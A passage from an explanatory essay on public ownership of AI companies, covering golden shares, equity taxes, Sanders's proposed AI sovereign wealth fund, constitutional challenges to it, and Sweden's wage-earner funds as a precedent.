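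These cases show that governments interfere, but they are weak evidence about golden shares, because in all three the state held a large ordinary stake. They also lack a comparison with similar companies that had no state owner. Deutsche Telekom might have defended its copper network anyway, as many private telephone companies did, and R Street accepts that Airbus became a serious competitor to Boeing. For a true golden share, R Street relies on Granite City, where the government kept open a plant that US Steel wanted to stop using. That may have been wasteful, but the wider effect on US Steel's costs or technology will take years to appear.

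R Street also argues that a politician who influences an AI company might affect what its models tell millions of people about politics, whereas influence over a steel company can save jobs in a particular town. The models' answers could change even if the golden share didn't mention them, because the company might alter them to get consent for something else.

### Regulating a company the state partly owns

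A government that owns part of a company loses money when it regulates that company strictly. Axios raised this concern about OpenAI's offer, since the government would have a financial interest in its own decision on whether to restrict the release of an OpenAI model. Avi-Yonah relates that Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, two former officials who ran the CHIPS programme, raised a similar concern about Intel, asking whether policymakers would act as national stewards or as shareholders.

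If delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by $20 billion, the federal government would lose $1 billion on a 5% stake, which is very little next to its budget of about $7 trillion. Politicians might care more if the shares were in children's accounts, because millions of families would see their balances fall. A stake in only one company would also give the government a reason to favour that company. If a rule moved $100 billion of value from OpenAI to a competitor, a government with 5% of OpenAI alone would lose $5 billion, while one with 5% of each would lose nothing. Altman's suggestion that every leading developer contribute shares would therefore remove the reason to favour OpenAI, but not the reason to regulate the whole industry lightly.

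Some evidence of this conflict comes from other industries. Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman (2006) studied the prices that new telephone companies in 15 EU countries paid to connect to the established company's network. Where the state owned more of the established company, regulators set higher prices, which helped that company. The effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016) found that publicly owned American power plants and water utilities broke environmental rules more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized. Those utilities mostly belonged to local governments that answered to voters, so the result may not apply to a minority stake in a private company.

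A golden share with no claim on profits avoids the financial conflict but leaves a political one, which Avi-Yonah acknowledges for government shareholdings in general. If an AI system causes serious harm, voters may blame the government for not preventing it. Fear of blame could make officials more careful, but it could also make them reluctant to admit that anything went wrong.

### Who checks the holder

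In the United States, there are very few checks on how the president uses the US Steel share. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, explains that courts can't review a president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security. They can review the terms of the resulting agreement, but those terms only have to address a threat that the executive branch defined. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, and an appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government must at least show them the unclassified evidence and let them respond to it. In *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025), the order that allowed the deal, Trump also reserved the authority to issue further orders.

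The Harvard comment argues for the golden share on the grounds that the companies agreed to it, that earlier national security agreements contained many of the same terms, and that a veto is more flexible than a fixed ban because the company can try to persuade the government. The first argument is weak, since the companies would have lost a $14 billion deal if they had refused. Flexibility is an advantage for a company that gets on well with the president, but one that has criticised the president might prefer a fixed ban because the same rule would apply to everyone.

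The person who holds the veto and the officials who advise on it all serve the president. When the Treasury and Commerce departments replace Trump as the named holder, two officials will have to sign instead of one, but a president can dismiss both secretaries. Elections are a limited check, since few voters will know why a merger failed or what the company promised to save it. The worry is greater for AI, because a president could use a developer's technology as well as regulate it. A president could offer to approve a merger in exchange for secret access to a powerful model, and neither side would have a reason to disclose the deal.

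Belgium's golden shares in gas companies suggest a safer design: a veto with a narrow purpose, a short deadline, and written reasons that a court can review. Congress could add an expiry date and give the veto to a body whose members the president can't dismiss at will. However, the Supreme Court has been increasingly willing to let presidents remove such officials. Congress could also require the government to publish every request for consent and any conditions it attached, which would make side deals harder to hide.

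The deadline would be the hardest part to apply to AI. In Belgium a decision took effect if the minister didn't object in time. This rule protects a company from an official who stalls to extract concessions. But if an AI company asked to publish the weights of a dangerous model and the government missed the deadline, nobody could reverse the release.

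## Taxes paid in voting shares

A golden share lets a government block a company's decisions, but the government needs votes to choose the directors. It could get them through an equity tax, under which a company issues new shares to a public fund instead of paying cash. The founder keeps every share but owns a smaller percentage of the company.

Paying in shares also avoids the two problems that make unsold gains hard to tax. The company doesn't need cash, and nobody has to value the company, because 5% of the shares is 5% of the company at any price.

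### The proposal to share the algorithm

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time equity tax on companies that own generative AI. They want the tax to compensate the public for the writing and conversations that developers used as training data, give displaced workers part of the profits, and give the public a voice in how the companies are run.

They think the tax would reach companies that an income tax misses. A company with losses would still owe it. So would a tax-exempt organisation, which matters in AI because a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. A company also couldn't avoid the tax by moving profits to a low-tax country, since a share in the parent company is a claim on its business everywhere.

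Bearer-Friend and Polcz would let the Treasury define "AI company" and revise the definition as companies found ways around it. Officials could compare a company's tax return with what it tells investors, customers and journalists, and large buyers of AI would have to report their purchases. Small companies could be exempt. A chip maker could owe the tax if it earned more than a set percentage of its revenue from AI companies. Control over the definition would give the Treasury a good deal of power, because it would decide which companies the public partly owned.

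The simplest way to pay would be in the same mix of share classes the company already has. The fund's percentage of the votes would then equal its percentage of the profits, even at a dual-class company, but the fund would also own part of any unrelated business. The company could instead move its AI into a subsidiary and give the fund shares in that. The public's stake would then cover only the AI business, but the parent might shift profits out of the subsidiary, and there would be no other outside shareholders to object. Congress could also create a special share with its own board seats, votes and claim on profits.

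Bearer-Friend and Polcz don't name a tax rate, but they want the stake to be too small to control the company. They would charge the tax only once, because even a low yearly rate would eventually add up to control. If every citizen received a few shares, hardly anyone would vote them effectively, so a public fund with an appointed or elected board would work better. The fund would keep the shares and could borrow against them. Public pension funds often earn less than private ones, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept a lower return because revenue is only one of their goals.

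### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders adopted the idea at a much higher rate in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. The bill would give a public fund half of every company with yearly gross receipts of more than $200 million from AI. That covers AI data centres, the chips and other equipment in them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Treasury would adjust the operations threshold each year as training became more efficient.

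Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) suggests that the threshold would count money from all sources, but the proposal's text counts only receipts from AI businesses. The threshold is still hard to apply. For example, Meta's data centres help it sell advertising, and the Treasury would have to decide how much of that revenue comes from AI.

The threshold also creates a cliff. A company with receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares. A developer that kept its best model in-house and sold nothing could stay below the threshold however powerful it became. Investors valued one lab, Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion in 2025, before it had a product.

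A company above the threshold would have to issue the fund new shares of every class, in proportion to those that already exist, until the fund held 50%, even if the company's charter forbade it. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund, so the new shares could not dilute the public's stake. A company that underpaid would owe a larger stake, apparently 60%.

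Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and elect as many representatives to each company's board as those votes allowed. Directors normally have to serve the company and its shareholders, but the fund's directors would instead promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this reduced profits, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

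The bill would also give an AI company 90 days to drop every other business, and would bar it from sharing an officer or director with a company outside AI. Musk could no longer run both SpaceX's rockets and its AI business. Google would have 90 days to separate its search engine from Gemini and its data centres, whereas the Bell System took nearly two years to separate its local telephone companies after agreeing to do so. The bill also bars any entity engaged in another business from holding an AI company, which, read literally, might exclude many ordinary institutional investors.

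Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments, health care, education, housing and similar purposes. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that this would fund a first payment of more than $1,000 a person.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it in the Congress elected in November.

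### How many new shares the fund needs

Suppose a company has *N* shares and issues *n* new ones to the fund. The fund's stake is *s* = *n* / (*N* + *n*), so the company has to issue *s* / (1 − *s*) new shares for each existing one. A 50% stake takes one new share for each existing one, and a 5% stake takes one for every 19.

If the new shares have the same mix of classes as the existing ones, every other shareholder's percentage of the votes is multiplied by 1 − *s*. The table applies this to the founder from the earlier example, who has 15 of 100 shares and 63.8% of the votes.

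| Fund's stake in every class | New shares per 100 existing | Founder's votes | Fund's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 63.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 5.3 | 60.6% | 5% |
| 20% | 25 | 51.1% | 20% |
| 22% | 28.2 | 49.8% | 22% |
| 50% | 100 | 31.9% | 50% |

The founder loses the majority of votes once the fund holds about 22% of the company. If the fund received only ordinary one-vote shares, as in the previous section, it would need about 39%. Even if it held half of the company in ordinary shares, the fund would have 29.9% of the votes and the founder 44.8%. An equity tax therefore limits a founder's control far more if it includes the super-voting shares.

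Giving the fund shares in every class would also weaken founders who control the board through one special class. At SpaceX, the fund would get half of the Class B shares, and Musk's portion of that class would fall from 93.6% to 46.8%. The result is less clear at Anthropic, where a single share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The company would presumably have to issue a second such share to the fund, but the bill doesn't say how the two holders would divide the votes.

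With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block anything that needs a majority. It could also usually win votes on its own, because some shareholders never vote. If the other shareholders cast nine tenths of their votes, the fund would have 52.6% of the votes cast. That would give it control for most purposes, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz wanted to avoid in their original proposal.

### Who would control the fund

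The president would appoint the seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. Both leaders come from the majority party in their chamber, though Sanders's office describes the names as bipartisan. For five of the seats, the leaders would have to consult the senior member of the other party on a committee but wouldn't have to follow the advice. The bill doesn't set a minimum length for a list, so a leader could submit a single name.

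A party that held the presidency and both houses could therefore fill four of the seven seats, enough to win any simple-majority vote. The commissioners would vote half of the shares in every large American AI company, giving them more power over the industry than any founder has.

In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz defend the commission as a bipartisan body modelled on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The bill allows commissioners to be dismissed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though the courts could strike down that limit. It bars them from owning shares in AI companies and from working for one for five years after leaving office, and it requires them to publish their votes every quarter. But the Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president normally replaces only a few. The commissioners would serve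 five-year terms that the bill doesn't stagger, so one president could appoint all seven at about the same time.

The law professor Ilya Somin asks Sanders's supporters whether they would want a president like Trump to control the AI industry. Jennifer Huddleston and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute share R Street's concern about political influence over what chatbots say. They add, in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (2026), that a government with a large stake might get access to users' data. The bill prohibits neither. A ban on using the fund's votes to obtain private data or change political content would be a sensible addition, though hard to enforce inside a boardroom.

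Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the realistic alternative, a voluntary deal between Trump and the companies, would be worse. They think it would probably give the public shares without votes, on secret terms that a later administration could cancel. A statute would at least treat every company alike.

### Is it a tax or a taking?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, Somin argues that seizing half of a company's stock is plainly a taking. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court found a taking because New York had made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box. He argues that calling the seizure a tax doesn't change this, because otherwise the government could take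 over a house by demanding a tax payable in the right to use the land. He adds that control is central to ownership and that Sanders openly wants control.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply by citing *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law on oyster shells. Beginning in 1927, the law required oyster packers to hand over 10% of their empty shells, or the market value in cash if the state preferred. The state put the shells back on the oyster beds for young oysters to grow on. The packers accepted that Maryland could have charged them the same amount in money, and the justices saw no material difference to a packer between giving up the money and giving up the shells.

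A listed share is also close to cash for a small investor, but not for a founder, who would keep the votes if the company paid in cash. The Sanders bill doesn't allow payment in cash, since that would defeat its purpose. Requiring shares instead of cash makes an equity tax useful against concentrated power, but it also weakens the best precedent for the tax. The 1929 opinion also noted that the shells were not worth much, whereas half of SpaceX is worth a great deal.

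A newer case helps Somin. The Department of Agriculture used to make raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government to keep prices up. SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) summarises the ruling that the government must pay for personal property it takes, as it must for land. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that raisins are the fruit of the growers' labour, whereas the oysters had not been the packers' property, according to Government Executive's *Supreme Court To USDA* (2015). When a lawyer made a similar argument before the Supreme Court, Justice Elena Kagan asked why the shells didn't belong to the fishermen once they had caught the oysters. The 1929 opinion didn't depend on who had owned the oysters, some of which came from other states. Still, by Roberts's test, a company's shares are more like the raisins than the oysters. The best answer to Somin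 is probably that the raisin programme wasn't a tax.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also point out that issuing new shares doesn't confiscate any old ones. Shareholders keep all their shares, but each is worth less. A court might accept this reasoning for a 5% tax. For a 50% tax, it would have to decide whether halving the value of every share differs from taking half the shares.

Even if the levy counts as a tax, Congress may lack the power to impose it in this form. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population. Suppose two states have equal populations, but one has $900 billion of AI companies and the other has $100 billion. To raise $100 billion, Congress would have to collect $50 billion from each, at a rate of 5.6% in the first state and 50% in the second. Dividing the tax by population could hardly work for a few companies that are mostly in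 California.

The law professors David Schizer and Steven Calabresi argue that a wealth tax is a direct tax under the Constitution's original meaning, according to TaxProf Blog's *Schizer & Calabresi*. The bill calls its levy an excise, a tax on an activity, which Congress doesn't have to divide among the states by population. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that courts would likely see an equity tax as a property tax in economic effect. They rely partly on Glogower (2024), who reads the rule about direct taxes narrowly. Glogower would also limit the taxing power based on who pays and how severe the burden is, however, and a 50% tax on one small group might fail under those limits too. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court expressly left open whether Congress may tax people's holdings.

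The bill as written would probably lose in court. If a judge ordered compensation, the government would owe around $7 trillion, about as much as it spends in a year. A 5% tax that companies could pay in either cash or shares would be more likely to survive in court, but companies with controlling founders would pay in cash.

### One shareholder on rival boards

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that the fund would own half of companies that are supposed to compete. Suppose a price cut would raise one developer's profit by $1 billion and lower a rival's by $1.5 billion. The first developer's other shareholders would want the cut. A fund that owned half of both companies would gain $500 million and lose $750 million, so it would be better off without the cut. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars the same person from serving as a director of two competitors for a similar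 reason.

The bill makes fair competition one of the fund's goals and forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate how rivals compete. American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the fund's directors have the same instructions. Large investment funds already own shares in competing companies, but they hold much less than half of each company and don't have to pursue public goals.

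The ban on coordination could also defeat one of the bill's main purposes. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. If the commission made only one developer delay a model, that developer's rivals would get ahead. If the commission made every developer delay, it would arguably be coordinating how they compete, and a shareholder could sue. Congress could make an exception for safety, but the commission would then have a legal way to manage the whole industry.

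### Investment and moving abroad

Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that an equity tax would make AI a less attractive investment and that public directors might delay some projects. They think AI profits are large enough to withstand this, but call any forecast speculative.

The Sanders bill would discourage investment more than their version, because it keeps taxing new shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $20 billion. The company is then worth $120 billion, and the new investors want a sixth of it. The fund must again own half, or $60 billion, which leaves the older private shareholders with $40 billion instead of the $50 billion they had before. They lose 50 cents for every dollar the company raises. A company could avoid this by borrowing or using its profits. Both are easier for Google than for a young developer with losses, so the rule might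 protect the largest companies from new rivals.

A tax charged only once has the opposite weakness, because the public's stake shrinks as the company sells new shares. If a company gave the fund 5% and then sold a fifth of itself to new investors in each of four funding rounds, the public's stake would fall to about 2%.

Companies might also leave the country. Under the bill, a foreign company that took over an American AI company would still count as American if the AI company's old shareholders owned more than half of the foreign company. It would also count as American if it was run mainly from the United States and had at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income there. There is an exception for a company with substantial business in its new home country. These rules would cover a company that moved only on paper. Researchers could still resign and start a new company in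 London or Singapore, although it would need a lot of compute.

It's less clear what would happen to companies that were never American. The bill's definition covers "any corporation or partnership" and doesn't mention nationality, so it might apply to TSMC. The US government has no obvious way to make a Taiwanese company issue shares, and other governments could respond by demanding shares in American companies.

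### Selling shares or keeping votes

A yearly payout of 5% on $7 trillion is $350 billion. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, while admitting that many AI companies aren't profitable. To fund the payout, the companies would have to pay all shareholders 5% of their value, or $700 billion a year. If they paid 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, about $200 for each American.

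The fund could make up the difference by selling shares. Roll Call reports that it would not be allowed to, but the bill says only that no payout may require a sale. That seems to leave the choice to the commission. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a fund with such a large stake could sell shares regularly without losing its influence.

The fund would be the largest voter only temporarily. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year and the buyers kept the votes, its share of the vote would fall from 50% to 31.5% after nine years. The founder in the example, with 31.9%, would then be the largest voter again. This would happen sooner if super-voting shares dropped to one vote each when the fund sold them.

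Borrowing against the shares would let the fund keep its votes for longer. But the debt would grow, and a sharp fall in the price of AI shares could force the fund to sell at low prices. The commissioners could also press the companies for larger dividends, which would leave less money for new data centres and research.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

The closest historical precedent is a 1975 proposal by Rudolf Meidner, an economist at Sweden's largest trade union confederation (LO), and two colleagues. Every year, larger companies would issue new shares worth 20% of that year's profit to funds controlled by the unions. The companies would keep the cash to invest, and ownership would gradually pass to the funds.

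If a company's yearly profit was 10% of its value, it would issue new shares equal to 2% of the existing ones each year, and the funds would own half of it after 35 years. At a profit rate of 20%, they would own half after about 18 years. Unlike the Sanders bill, the plan took most from the most profitable companies and nothing from those with losses, so, like an income tax, it would have collected nothing from an AI developer in its early years.

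LO adopted the plan in 1976, and employers fought it for years. In October 1983 about 75,000 people marched against it in Stockholm. That December the Social Democratic government passed a much weaker law. Under it, companies paid in cash, through a tax on high profits and a small levy on wages, and five regional funds used the money to buy shares on the stock market. Each fund could hold at most 8% of the votes in a listed company.

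The payments stopped in 1990, when the funds owned only a few per cent of the Swedish stock market. The funds had mostly behaved like ordinary investors. A centre-right government took office in 1991 and abolished them, and much of their money went to new research foundations.

No Swedish company ever had to pay the tax in new shares, so the funds provide no evidence on how an equity tax affects investment or whether it reduces a founder's control. They are better evidence about politics, because the plan needed decades to transfer control, which gave its opponents time to weaken it and then win an election. Sanders's tax would transfer half of the votes within months, but a later Congress could still abolish the fund and sell its shares, perhaps back to the founders.
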